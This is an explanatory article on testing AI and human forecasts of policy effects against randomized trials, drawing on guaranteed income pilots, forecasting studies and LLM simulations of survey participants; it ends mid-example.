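# Checking AI Policy Advice Against Randomized Trials

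## What an AI policy recommendation claims and what a trial can check

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily answer questions about public policy, such as whether job training raises earnings or whether schools should lock away phones. Experts disagree with one another and with the public on many such questions. But almost any answer rests on a prediction of roughly how much a policy would change some outcome. Researchers can check such a prediction against a randomized trial, which assigns people or places by chance to a policy or to a comparison group, so that later differences between the groups reflect the policy.

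Economists have started to run such checks on AI systems. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had language models estimate the results of economics studies from the plans researchers had filed, then compared the estimates with findings that came out later. Nearly all the studies were randomized trials. A good score on such a test is evidence for only some parts of a policy recommendation.

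### One contested question

Guaranteed income programs pay people a regular sum to spend as they like. *Right on Time* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Economic Security Project, counts more than 250 pilots across 40 US states and the District of Columbia in the past decade. Cook County, which contains Chicago, started one in 2022 with $42 million of federal pandemic relief and sent 3,250 households $500 a month for two years, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Cook County continues guaranteed income program in 2026 budget*. The county then put $7.5 million of its 2026 budget into continuing the program. On November 19, 2026, its board raised the funding to $12.5 million for the following year, according to *Cook County made history on guaranteed income* by Tramil and Hobbs (2026), two campaigners for the program.

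People who follow the research disagree about whether cash programs are worth the money. Burnside (2025) argues in *Despite Misleading Reporting, Guaranteed Income Programs Help Families* that the pilots overwhelmingly show recipients doing better economically. AEI's *Free Cash to Poor Families Isn't Helping the Kids* cites a trial in which monthly cash for new mothers made no difference to their children's development by age four. Researchers at the University of Chicago Urban Labs, who summarized the most rigorous trials for Cook County's policymakers, warn that cash affected some outcomes in one study but did not affect the same outcomes in another.

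Suppose a county commissioner asks an AI system whether to keep a program, and the answer is yes. Written out in full, that recommendation has four parts: the predicted effects on named outcomes, the cost, who gains or loses, and a way of weighing the outcomes against each other.

A trial can directly test the part of a recommendation that predicts effects. For example, the system might predict that recipients will work an hour or two less each week. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect. Two nonprofits in Texas and Illinois paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40, whom the researchers randomly chose from a pool of 3,000. The other 2,000 received $50 a month. Those who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours less per week than the others.

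Most of a cash program's cost can be calculated without a trial. Cook County's payments alone came to $39 million ($500 a month to 3,250 households for 24 months). A trial helps estimate the part that depends on recipients' behavior. When recipients earn less, they pay less tax, and Vivalt and colleagues put the lost revenue at about 4 cents for every dollar handed out.

A trial can also show effects on people other than the recipient if the researchers measured them. In the $1,000-a-month trial, participants' partners worked less even though they received no payments, and participants and partners together cut their work by about 2.5 hours a week. The data do not cover taxpayers or families who applied for the money and did not get it.

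A recommendation also depends on how the adviser weighs the outcomes. Recipients in the trial used most of the time they gained for leisure. A commissioner who wants public money to move people into jobs will count those hours as a loss, while one who thinks a parent on a low wage deserves a free evening will count them as a benefit. Vivalt and colleagues write that their results "provide support for both sides of this debate", and they remind policymakers that recipients showed by their own choices how much they value time away from work. A trial ten times the size would measure the hours more precisely, but the two commissioners would still disagree. Landry (2024), a researcher at the Jain Family Institute, collected three headlines about the same cash study: that the money leaves the poor worse off, that the results prove its critical role in supporting families, and that the report card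 is incomplete. Writers can reach opposite verdicts from the same accurate numbers if they stress different outcomes or value them differently.

An AI system could therefore predict every outcome correctly and still recommend something that a well-informed voter would reject.

### How a trial yields an effect

Cook County reports that 56% of participants in its cash pilot felt less stress and 70% said the program had helped their mental health. These figures cover only people who received the money. Payments began in 2022, as the pandemic receded, so some recipients might have felt better without them. Measuring the effect of the payments requires a comparison with similar people who didn't receive them, which is why the University of Chicago Inclusive Economy Lab (2025) recommends a randomized trial or a lottery.

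If a computer picks at random who gets $1,000 a month, both groups will have roughly equal proportions of ambitious people, sick people and people about to lose their jobs, including people whose circumstances no survey would pick up. The average difference in an outcome between the groups therefore estimates the treatment effect, the change that the policy causes. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the $1,000-a-month trial found a large but short-lived improvement in stress. A survey of recipients alone could hardly have separated the payment's fading effect from the effects of everything else that happened in those years.

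Working hours illustrate the arithmetic. The comparison group worked an average of 30.28 hours a week, counting people without jobs as zero. The estimated effect of the larger payment was −1.29 hours.

To compare this effect with effects on other outcomes, researchers divide it by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people normally differ. The SD of weekly hours in the comparison group was 19.83, so the effect is −1.29 ÷ 19.83, or about −0.065 SD. The same calculation works for children's test scores. *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports on Baby's First Years, the trial that AEI cites, in which 1,000 mothers below the poverty line received either $333 or $20 a month starting shortly after the birth. At age four, children in the $333 group scored 0.58 points higher on a test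 of executive function, the ability to hold a rule in mind and switch to another. The SD in the $20 group was 10.48 points, so the effect is 0.055 SD. This puts hours and test points on the same scale, but the scale doesn't measure importance, and deciding whether 0.065 SD of work matters more than 0.055 SD of executive function still requires weighing one outcome against the other.

Both numbers are estimates of the true effect. If the computer had drawn a different 1,000 names, the result would have been a little higher or lower, and this chance gap between the reported effect and the true one is the sampling error. Its typical size, the standard error, depends on how much people vary and how many take part. For a plain comparison of 1,000 people with 2,000, it is about 19.83 × √(1/1,000 + 1/2,000), or 0.77 hours. The researchers reduced it to 0.63 hours by adjusting for what they knew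 about each participant beforehand. A range of two standard errors on either side of the reported effect runs from about −2.5 hours to just under zero. To halve the standard error, they would have needed four times as many people.

Sampling error also affects how to interpret a result of "no effect". Noble and colleagues expected from earlier research that the payments would improve children's outcomes by at least 0.20 SD, and they planned a trial large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting that. None of their four main outcomes showed a statistically significant effect. The estimate for vocabulary was −0.03 SD with a standard error of about 0.07, which makes a true gain of 0.20 very unlikely. The estimate for brain activity was 0.10 SD with a similar standard error, so a true gain of 0.20 remains possible. A forecaster who had predicted 0.20 for both would have been clearly wrong about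 vocabulary but might still have been right about brain activity.

### Scoring a prediction

When a forecast and a result are in the same units, there are several ways to measure how good the forecast was, and they can give very different answers. Suppose two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, predict the effects of four invented policies. Ana is excellent at telling which policies work best but doubles every effect, while Ben gives the same number every time.

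| Policy (invented) | Trial result (SD) | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reminders | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Job coaching | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Summer school | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Tutoring | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.0089 | 0.0025 |

The crudest score counts how often the forecast had the right direction, and both get four out of four. Someone who always predicts a small benefit will usually get the direction right, because researchers mostly test things they expect to help, and Vivalt found relatively few negative effects among the studies in the sample.

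Correlation measures whether higher forecasts go with higher results. Ana's correlation is 1, because doubling every number keeps their order and relative spacing the same. Ben's correlation can't be calculated, because his forecasts never vary.

Mean squared error reverses the ranking, putting Ben ahead of Ana. It is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and result, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones. Ana's error is more than three times Ben's. Each of her misses is exactly as large as the effect itself, so she scores the same as someone who answered "zero" all four times. The benchmarks that Vivalt requires the models to beat include always answering zero and, closer to Ben, the average effect found in the other papers.

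Which score matters depends on the decision. If the four programs cost the same and the county can afford only one, it chooses tutoring based on Ana's ranking, and her exaggeration does no harm. If the county funds any program that delivers at least 0.08 SD for its price, it approves job coaching based on Ana's estimate of 0.10 SD and pays for an effect of 0.05 SD.

A trial's reported result contains sampling error, so even a forecaster who knew the true effect would not predict the result exactly. In the $1,000-a-month trial, the standard error on working hours was 0.032 SD, so this forecaster would have an expected squared error of about 0.001, which is 40% of Ben's total. Where the data allow, Vivalt corrects for this by subtracting the squared standard error from the squared error of the forecast, which leaves an estimate of the forecaster's own error.

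None of these scores takes the forecaster's uncertainty into account. Vivalt therefore also asks each model for the 10th and 90th percentiles of its forecast of the study's result, which form an 80% predictive interval. If about 80% of results fall inside such intervals, the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that its stated reliability matches its actual reliability. If only half do, the forecaster is overconfident, and a commissioner who took the intervals at face value would run more risk than she thought.

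The intervals also have to allow for sampling error. Even a forecaster who knew the true effect on working hours would need an interval about 1.6 hours wide to capture the reported figure 80% of the time. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful forecast, since a forecaster who gave every policy the same wide interval could capture 80% of the results without helping the county choose a policy.

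### Why the results must be new to the model

A language model is trained on text published before its training cutoff, so its training data may include any trial results published by then. The findings on the $1,000 payments have been public since July 2024, and every model in Vivalt's comparison has a later cutoff, the earliest being September 30, 2024, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A model that answers "about 1.3 hours less" may therefore be repeating the paper. Researchers call it leakage when the training data contain the result a model is asked to predict, in which case the test measures memory.

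A commissioner who wants to know what happened in Texas and Illinois needs a model that remembers the results. But a good score on old trials may reflect that memory, so it doesn't show that the model can advise on a program nobody has tried. Drawing on earlier, similar studies does not count as leakage, since any human expert would do the same.

So a fair test uses results that first became public after the cutoff. A paper's date is not enough to establish that, because researchers may have already shared the findings in talks, slides or interviews. Vivalt found seminar and conference abstracts that revealed findings before the papers came out, and dropped every paper for which any result had appeared early. A model can also have more than one cutoff date. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives May 2025 for reliable knowledge and August 2025 for the end of the training data, and only the later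 date is safe to use. The models also had to answer without web search, because they could have used it to find results published after the cutoff.

### Two ways to get a prediction out of a model

One way to get a prediction from a model is to have it play the participants. For the cash trial, a researcher would describe a 28-year-old renter in Dallas with one child and a part-time job, tell the model that she now receives $1,000 a month, and ask how many hours she works. The researcher would repeat this for hundreds of different people, then do the same with $50. The difference between the two averages is the predicted treatment effect. This method suits experiments in which people read something and answer a question, because the model produces the same kind of answer. Predicting three years of decisions about jobs, childcare and rent from written replies requires much more extrapolation.

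The other way is a direct forecast, in which the model reads a description of the study and estimates the effect. The description is often the study's registered plan, the public account of design and outcomes that researchers file before they know the results. In one question, Vivalt asked by how many percentage points a set of pricing schemes would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something. The model answers as an economist might, rather than as a shopper, so it can use whatever it has learned about earlier experiments, theory, and the tendency of effects to be small.

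The two methods can fail for different reasons, so evidence that one works is weak evidence that the other does. A simulation goes wrong if the simulated people respond differently from real ones, even if the model can summarize the research literature accurately. A direct forecast can go wrong because that literature is thin or misleading.

### Why a trial is an imperfect yardstick

A trial's estimate can depend on the data source as well as on sampling error, which complicates scoring a forecast against it. Vivalt and colleagues report three estimates of how much the payments reduced employment among recipients: 2.3 percentage points from surveys, 6.6 points from state payroll records, and 4.1 points, the figure they prefer, from the two sources combined. Payroll records miss some contract and gig work, and only some of the participants could be matched to them. A model that forecast a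 drop of 2.5 points would look excellent or poor depending on which figure the tester used.

When outcomes are measured also matters. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year of payments, but by the second year the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Dropout can also bias a comparison. In Baby's First Years, 94.7% of eligible families in the $333 group provided at least some data at age four, compared with 87.8% in the $20 group. Noble and colleagues tried several corrections and the results held up, but they had no measure of the same skills at birth, so they could not rule out that the missing children differed from those measured.

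Some published findings also fail when other researchers repeat the study, and effects differ between people and places. The nonprofits behind the $1,000 payments excluded anyone in publicly subsidized housing and households that received certain disability benefits, but a county program might well include them. If a larger program led tens of thousands of people in one labor market to cut their hours at once, employers might have to raise wages, and prices could rise too. A trial with 3,000 participants spread over nineteen counties cannot detect that, and Vivalt and colleagues leave the effects of a full-scale program to later research.

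## How well human experts predict trial results

Without an AI system, the Cook County commissioner would get a prediction from a consultant, an academic or county staff, so the value of the AI's forecast depends partly on how good theirs would have been. For about ten years, researchers have measured how well people forecast by asking them to predict a study's results before they are public.

Many of these forecasts come through the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and invite predictions. Its newsletters list surveys that take 5 to 20 minutes, including one on the effects of cash transfers in Chicago and Cook County. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzes all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024, which drew 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people. It includes study results for 66 of the projects.

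On average, people expected larger effects than the studies found. But the average forecast was still quite predictive, as effects tended to be larger where it was higher. The forecasters were a little like Ana, the invented forecaster who doubled every effect but ranked the policies correctly, although real forecasters sometimes get the order wrong.

Academics predicted results more accurately than other people, though DellaVigna and Vivalt called the difference slight in the first version of the paper. Expertise in the study's field didn't improve accuracy. This finding implies that a commissioner with a question about job training would not get a more accurate prediction by asking a labor economist instead of an academic from another field.

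People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Vivalt (2025), announcing the paper on social media, attributed this to overconfident individuals, who could be tracked across surveys. A commissioner who hires the most confident-sounding consultant may therefore do worse than one who picks at random. Past accuracy is a better guide, because people who did well on some studies tended to do well on others. A paid panel of regular forecasters was also more accurate than other users, but repeat forecasters in general were not, so practice alone can't explain the panel's advantage.

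### How far the forecasts overshoot

Several studies measured the overestimate. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalyzed forecasts that 640 behavioral scientists had made for five earlier research projects. Three of the projects tested nudges, which are light attempts to change behavior, such as a reworded letter or a text message. Two of these were megastudies, large experiments that each test many interventions on the same outcome. The third, by DellaVigna and Linos, combined 126 trials from two of the largest nudge units in the United States, teams that test nudges for governments. The table also includes *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, a study of political phone calls by Ahrenshop and colleagues.

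| What people forecast | Forecasters | Average forecast | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 nudges to visit the gym | 90 practitioners | 2.5 extra visits a week | About 0.17 extra visits a week |
| 22 text-message programs for flu vaccination | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 more people vaccinated per 100 | 2.1 more per 100 |
| Trials from two nudge units | 237 behavioral scientists | 4.98 percentage points | 1.61 percentage points |
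| Recorded calls from politicians to voters | 280 academics and research staff | Often more than five times the result | No significant effect |

The nudge-unit trials are the closest to a government's own decisions, and forecasts for them were about three times too high. DellaVigna and Linos observed that people who had run more trials were less biased. In Bowen's reanalysis, people who had never run a nudge trial overshot by about 3.6 points, and those who had run more than five overshot by 2.2. This difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the most experienced people still forecast more than twice the actual effect.

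In the phone-call trial, members of the provincial assembly in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, Pakistan, recorded messages for their constituents, some with a question that people could answer by pressing a key. The calls did not measurably change what voters thought of the politician or the government. The forecasters also misjudged how people would respond. They expected just over half of households to pick up, which was about 25 points too low, and just over half of those to answer the question, which was about 25 points too high.

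Ahrenshop and colleagues also ran an experiment on the forecasters. Before asking them to predict how many people would respond, they told some of them that a small pilot of the calls had found no effect. Forecasters unfamiliar with the research area lowered their forecast of answers to the question by 16 points, while those who called themselves familiar with it did not lower theirs at all. This may be one reason field expertise doesn't improve predictions.

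A single trial that found no effect is a harsh test, because anyone who expects a modest benefit will look too optimistic. The other rows cover dozens of interventions, many of which had some effect, so they don't have this problem.

Bowen suggests several reasons for the optimism. Journals prefer significant results, so researchers mostly read about interventions that worked. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that the academic literature overstates the effects of nudges by a factor of six. People asked to predict a nudge's effect also focus on the nudge and overlook other things that affect whether someone goes to the gym, such as the weather and work schedules. How researchers ask may matter too. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, found that forecasts were mostly similar across question formats, but that people gave higher numbers when the answer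 slider covered a wider range.

### Choosing the better of two policies

Overestimates matter less when a county only has to choose between programs. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis tested this kind of choice using 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large randomized trials. The trials covered policies such as psychotherapy and cash transfers in Kenya, wage subsidies in Jordan and mask-wearing nudges in the United States. They provided 161 comparisons, each between two policies tested on the same outcome.

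Individual experts picked the policy with the larger effect 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They did well when comparing psychotherapy with cash in Kenya, but their accuracy was close to chance on the mask nudges.

Otis then pooled the forecasts. In one Swedish trial, researchers offered some people about $24 to get a COVID-19 vaccine and gave others information about its safety and effectiveness. The payment raised vaccination by about 4 percentage points and the information by 0.7. Fifty-two experts had forecast both effects. Otis drew thousands of random groups of these experts, averaged each group's forecasts, and counted a group as right if its average was higher for the payment than for the information. Single experts were right 55% of the time, groups of ten 95% of the time, and groups of thirty almost always.

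Across all seven trials, groups of ten chose correctly about 83% of the time, and groups of thirty 86%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first ten people. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2026) reports a similar result for growth and inflation forecasts, where 5 to 10 forecasters provided most of the benefit.

In some pairs, the two policies' effects differ so little that sampling error, which no forecaster can predict, may have decided which policy came out ahead. When Otis kept only pairs whose effects differed more clearly, groups of thirty were right 92% of the time. But the 161 comparisons come from only seven trials, and one policy can appear in many of them, so the 86% is less certain than the number of comparisons suggests.

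A broader collection of studies gives a weaker result. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, gathered 104 papers with human forecasts and tried six ways of combining the forecasts, including the average, the median and a vote, to choose between two policies. Only some of the six beat random guessing. Otis's forecasters were mainly economics faculty and PhD students, and forecasts from a wider mix of people and studies may be harder to combine well.

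### Why averaging helps, and when it doesn't

Suppose three advisers forecast the effect of the invented job coaching program from earlier, which the trial put at 0.05 SD. They say 0.02, 0.10 and 0.18. Their squared errors average 0.0068. The average of their forecasts is 0.10, which has a squared error of only 0.0025. The difference, 0.0043, is exactly the variance of the three forecasts, a measure of how much the advisers disagree. This holds for any group:

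average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average forecast + variance of their forecasts

Pooling removes the last term. Guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low, so the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses. But pooling does not remove the error the advisers share. If three hundred advisers replaced these three and their guesses were distributed the same way, the average would still be 0.10.

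A county therefore gains more by pooling forecasts when experts disagree than when they all make the same error. Bowen's figures include an example of each case. In the flu study, the typical individual had a squared error of 64, and the shared overestimate of 2.4 people per 100 accounts for about 6 of that, so averaging could have removed up to nine-tenths of the error. In the gym study, the typical individual's squared error was 6.0, and the shared overestimate of 2.3 visits a week accounts for 5.4 of that. Averaging could have removed only about a tenth of the error because the practitioners largely agreed with one another.

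Errors that experts share can also lead them to rank outcomes in the wrong order. Researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world to see how many would be returned to their owners. According to Evans and colleagues, economists predicted that 69% of wallets with no money would be returned, and 66% of those with $94. The actual rates were 39% and 66%, so money raised the return rate by 27 points, when the economists had expected it to lower the rate slightly. A larger panel with the same beliefs would have made the same mistake, and its forecast would have seemed more authoritative.

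The Swedish trial shows that an average of experts' predictions can contain more information than a vote, because it reflects how large a difference each expert expects. If each expert has a 55% chance of being right, a majority vote among ten is right only about 62% of the time, yet the averages of ten experts' predictions were right 95% of the time. This implies that the experts who favored the payment expected a large difference in its favor, while the others expected a small difference or none.

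### Simple rules as competitors

Bowen compared the behavioral scientists' forecasts with rules that need no expertise. For the three nudge projects, the rule was to always predict zero effect, and it was more accurate than the scientists in all three. On the nudge-unit trials, the scientists' mean squared error was 54.6, compared with 7.5 for the rule.

Doubling every effect, as Ana did, gives the same error as always forecasting zero, and the average forecasts in all three projects were more than twice the average result. Pooling the scientists' forecasts for the nudge-unit trials would not have fixed this, because their shared overestimate of 3.4 points alone contributes a squared error of at least 11. For the flu texts, the squared error is about 5.8 at best for a pooled panel and 4.8 for always forecasting zero, but both numbers are too uncertain to show which does better.

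Another of the five projects was a laboratory-style task. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked economists to predict how many points people would score by pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes under 15 different incentives. The economists first saw the scores for no pay, 1 cent per 100 points and 10 cents per 100 points. Bowen's rule was to draw straight lines between those three results, on the assumption that people care only about the money they can expect to earn. Individual economists did no better than the rule. They tended to give too much weight to psychology. For example, they predicted that delaying payment by two weeks would lower scores of about 2,000 points by 71 points, but it lowered them by 25.

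The economists were much more accurate as a group than individually. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, and DellaVigna and Pope report that it beat 96% of the individual forecasters. Citations, academic rank and field did not predict who was most accurate. As a group, the experts also had smaller errors than nonexperts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives.

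There are reasons not to make too much of the zero rule. Bowen chose the rules when the results were already public, although "no effect" is about the simplest rule possible. Nudges and text messages also tend to have small effects, which favors a forecast of zero. Ahrenshop and colleagues argue that zero is the right default for a typical trial, because about half of the randomized trials published in economics find no significant effect. But a null result doesn't rule out a real effect, so a high share of null results doesn't mean that the average effect is zero. The rule also doesn't help choose between two policies. In the Swedish trial, it gives the same forecast for the payment and the information.

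A county could instead combine a panel with a rule. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend giving more weight to people with a good record and shrinking the forecasts toward a more realistic figure. If Ana's forecasts were always double the result, halving them would correct them exactly, but real forecasters are less consistent. The nudge-unit results were about a third of what the experts predicted (1.61 ÷ 4.98 = 0.32). Multiplying the flu forecast by 0.32 gives 1.4 extra vaccinations per 100, much closer to the actual 2.1 than the original 4.5. Doing the same to the gym forecast gives 0.8 visits a week, which is still almost five times too high. Shrinking improved both forecasts, but the right amount differed between settings.

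### Which comparison is fair to the AI and to the experts

The right human comparison for an AI depends on what the person asking would otherwise have done. A commissioner who would otherwise call one consultant should compare the AI with one consultant, who may pick the better of two policies about two-thirds of the time. A single consultant is a low bar. On the nudge-unit trials, a forecaster could have had seven times the squared error of the zero rule and still beaten the typical expert.

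To support a claim that AI predicts policy effects better than experts do, its forecasts should be compared with the pooled forecasts of a panel of experts. Researchers can recruit such a panel through the Social Science Prediction Platform, which tells them that a survey typically gets 50 responses, more than the thirty people in Otis's largest groups. The panel's forecasts should also be shrunk using past results, since an AI that wins only because the humans are too optimistic could lose to the same humans after this simple correction. Asking one model many times is no substitute for a panel of different people, because Vivalt found that forecasts from identical requests had an average correlation of 97%, which leaves little disagreement for averaging to remove.

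Anyone who forecasts the size of an effect, human or AI, should at least beat the simple rule. Vivalt argues that where no trial exists, AI forecasts need only improve on human ones, but the paper's main comparisons are with simple rules, not with people forecasting the same trials. Bowen's result that the zero rule beats experts does not show that an AI that beats the zero rule also beats experts, because the two results come from different trials and a forecast of zero is much harder to beat when effects are tiny.

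A direct comparison would give experts and models the same trials and the same information. The models in Vivalt's study read the registered plans, while people who use the prediction platform often spend ten minutes on a survey. An expert with a week and the full plan might do better than experts have in published studies, and a county that pays for advice can reasonably expect that much preparation.

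## Predicting experiments by simulating the participants

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4 with human forecasts of the same experiments. The researchers had GPT-4 answer the survey questions in the role of one participant after another, then calculated the effects from its answers rather than asking it to estimate them directly. These predictions distinguished larger effects from smaller ones about as well as the pooled human forecasts did, but they were about twice as large as the actual effects.

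### From a profile to an effect

Suppose a county wants to know whether residents would support its cash program less if they knew what it cost. A researcher writes hundreds of short profiles that together resemble the population, such as a 46-year-old woman in Illinois with two years of college who usually votes Democratic. Each prompt to the model contains one profile, the text for one condition, and a question asking for a rating of support from 0 to 100. The researcher averages the model's ratings in each condition, then subtracts the average without the cost from the average with it. If the average is 61 without the cost and 55 with it, the predicted treatment effect is −6 points.

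The researcher can put the same simulated person in both conditions, so the two groups no longer differ by chance. Extra answers also cost very little money, and with enough of them the random variation in the averages nearly vanishes. But they only give a more precise estimate of the effect that this model produces with this prompt. If that effect is wrong, adding more simulated residents won't correct it.

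### Seventy survey experiments

Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments that measured 469 effects in nationally representative samples totaling 119,330 Americans. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to drop disappointing outcomes. The archive should therefore contain more small and null effects than a typical collection of published papers.

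GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), the 2024 preprint of the *Nature* paper, reported a correlation of 0.85, based on a slightly different count of effects and participants. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalyzed the data released with the *Nature* paper and found a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis.

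Leakage into GPT-4's training data could have produced such a result, but many of the studies had not been published or posted by its training cutoff, so their results can't have been in that data. The correlation remained high for those studies, and in the preprint it was 0.90, slightly higher than for the whole archive.

Several open-weight models also produced high correlations, which makes the work easier to check because anyone can download and keep these models. The economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the paper that a company can change or retire a model such as GPT-4 without notice, after which nobody can repeat the test.

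GPT-4 roughly matched the pooled human forecasts, and combining the two gave better forecasts than either alone. GPT-4 and the people must therefore have made partly different errors, so a county that has both kinds of forecast should combine them.

All 70 experiments were surveys, which suit this method best, so the results provide little evidence about how well a model could simulate the recipients of $1,000 a month over three years.

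### Right order, wrong size

The 2024 preprint shows how much the exaggeration mattered. The table gives each forecaster's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error).

| Forecaster | Typical error before rescaling | Typical error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.9 percentage points | 5.3 percentage points |
| Lay forecasters | 8.4 percentage points | 6.0 percentage points |

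Rescaling multiplied each of GPT-4's predictions by 0.56, so a predicted effect of 10 points became 5.6. This reduced GPT-4's mean squared error from about 119 to 28, so exaggeration accounted for roughly three-quarters of the original error. Rescaling the lay forecasters' predictions reduced their error by about half, from 71 to 36. The lay forecasters were more accurate than GPT-4 before rescaling and slightly less accurate after it.

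As with Ana, the invented forecaster who doubled every effect, the high correlation gave no warning of this, because it doesn't depend on the overall size of the forecasts. A short formula covers both cases:

gain over always forecasting zero = R² × (2s − 1) ÷ s²

The gain is the proportion by which the forecasts reduce the mean squared error compared with forecasting zero every time. Multiplying the forecasts by s minimizes that error, and R² is the gain after this rescaling. If the forecasts are already the right size, s is 1 and the gain is R². If they are twice too large, s is 0.5 and the gain is zero, however well they rank the policies. If they are more than twice too large, they do worse than forecasting zero every time.

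GPT-4 was close to that point. Shao and colleagues calculated that its original predictions had a mean squared error only 10% lower than a constant forecast of zero. After rescaling, the error was 66% lower than the zero forecast's. By the formula, these figures imply a best multiplier of about 0.52, close to the preprint's 0.56. Shao and colleagues chose the multiplier for each study using only the other studies, so the improvement did not come from fitting the multiplier to the results being predicted. Someone forecasting another experiment of the same kind could expect a similar benefit.

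A prediction counted as close to the human result if the 90% interval for its error lay entirely within 0.20 SD of zero. GPT-4's original predictions met this standard on 58 of the 156 comparisons, while forecasting zero effect every time met it on 72. The zero forecast did so well partly because the human effect was not statistically significant in 93 of the comparisons.

The more informative comparisons are the 16 that GPT-4 passed and a prediction of zero failed. A model with equally noisy predictions that did not respond to the experimental texts would be expected to produce between one and two such comparisons. GPT-4's predictions therefore contained information about the effects, even though its raw pass rate was lower than that of always predicting zero, which uses no information.

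Because simulations exaggerate effects, using them to plan a trial can lead a researcher to recruit too few participants. The number needed to detect an effect rises with the inverse square of its size. If the real effect is 0.56 times the simulated one, the trial needs about 3.2 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.56²) as one planned around the simulated effect. With too few participants, the researcher may well find no effect and conclude that a useful policy failed.

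Models may exaggerate effects partly for the same reason human experts overestimate them, since both learn from a literature that favors striking results. Real participants may also skim the paragraph, doubt it, or forget it before the question appears, whereas a simulated participant's answer depends on a prompt that contains little else.

Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. According to *The AI interviewer*, a paper on interviews conducted by language models, GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but distorted their sizes. It recovered only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Shao and colleagues add that the simulations often produced significant effects where the original experiments had found none.

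### Many interventions, one outcome

Choosing among similar options is a harder test than predicting 70 unrelated experiments, so Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled a second archive of 15 megastudies, which measured 606 effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated with the results less strongly than in the main archive, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

The 2024 preprint covered nine megastudies with 346 effects. The correlation was 0.47 for megastudies conducted as surveys and 0.27 for those conducted in the field, where researchers recorded what people did. On six megastudies with expert forecasts, GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.37 and the experts 0.25. The two were closer to tied on the larger set in the *Nature* paper.

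A correlation of 0.27 means that the predictions account for about 7% of the variation in the results (0.27²), compared with 72% for a correlation of 0.85. Part of the drop may come from the design of megastudies. The interventions in a megastudy all aim at the same outcome, and their true effects may differ by less than the sampling error. Across 70 experiments on different topics, some effects are large and others are near zero, so even a rough forecaster can tell many of them apart.

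Even a weak correlation is useful to a county with twenty draft letters and money to test five, because choosing the five by simulation should do better than choosing at random. The simulation would not show whether any of the five works well enough to justify the postage.

The same ability can help people who want to do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such content but still help someone pick the most effective messages from an existing set.

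### When realistic answers give the wrong effect

A county usually has no trial of its own to check a simulation against, but it may have an ordinary survey of residents. It could compare the simulated answers with the real ones. If the averages and the differences between groups match, the simulation seems trustworthy. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe as "heuristic" approaches that try to establish in this way that simulated and real behavior are interchangeable.

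Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether such a check works. They used a climate experiment in which researchers had randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 interventions or to none. For example, some participants learned how many scientists agree about climate change, and others wrote a letter to a future generation. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees (up to eight) that participants earned through a work task.

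Li and Ji built a profile of every participant from the survey data, including age, country, education, political views and household appliances. Three language models then predicted each person's answers. If the person had received an intervention, the prompt also contained its text. Li and Ji used the same simulated answers to measure how far each prediction was from the person's real answer and how far each predicted treatment effect was from the real effect.

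On a scale of 0 to 100, the three language models' answers differed from those of the real people by 24 to 26 points on average. Two standard regression methods, which learn from real answers, missed by 23 and 24 points, so all five methods were about equally realistic. But the language models missed the treatment effects by about 9 points, and the regressions by about 4. Some of each miss is sampling error, since the average country had only about 80 people per condition, but the regressions had to match the same noisy results. A county couldn't use such a regression for a policy that nobody has tried, because there would be no real answers to learn from, but the comparison shows that one method can have twice the error of another on treatment effects even when both are equally realistic.

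In an invented example, real people rate their support for a policy at 60 on average, or 62 after reading a message.

| | Average without message | Average with message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Simulation A | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Simulation B | 60 | 65 | 5 |

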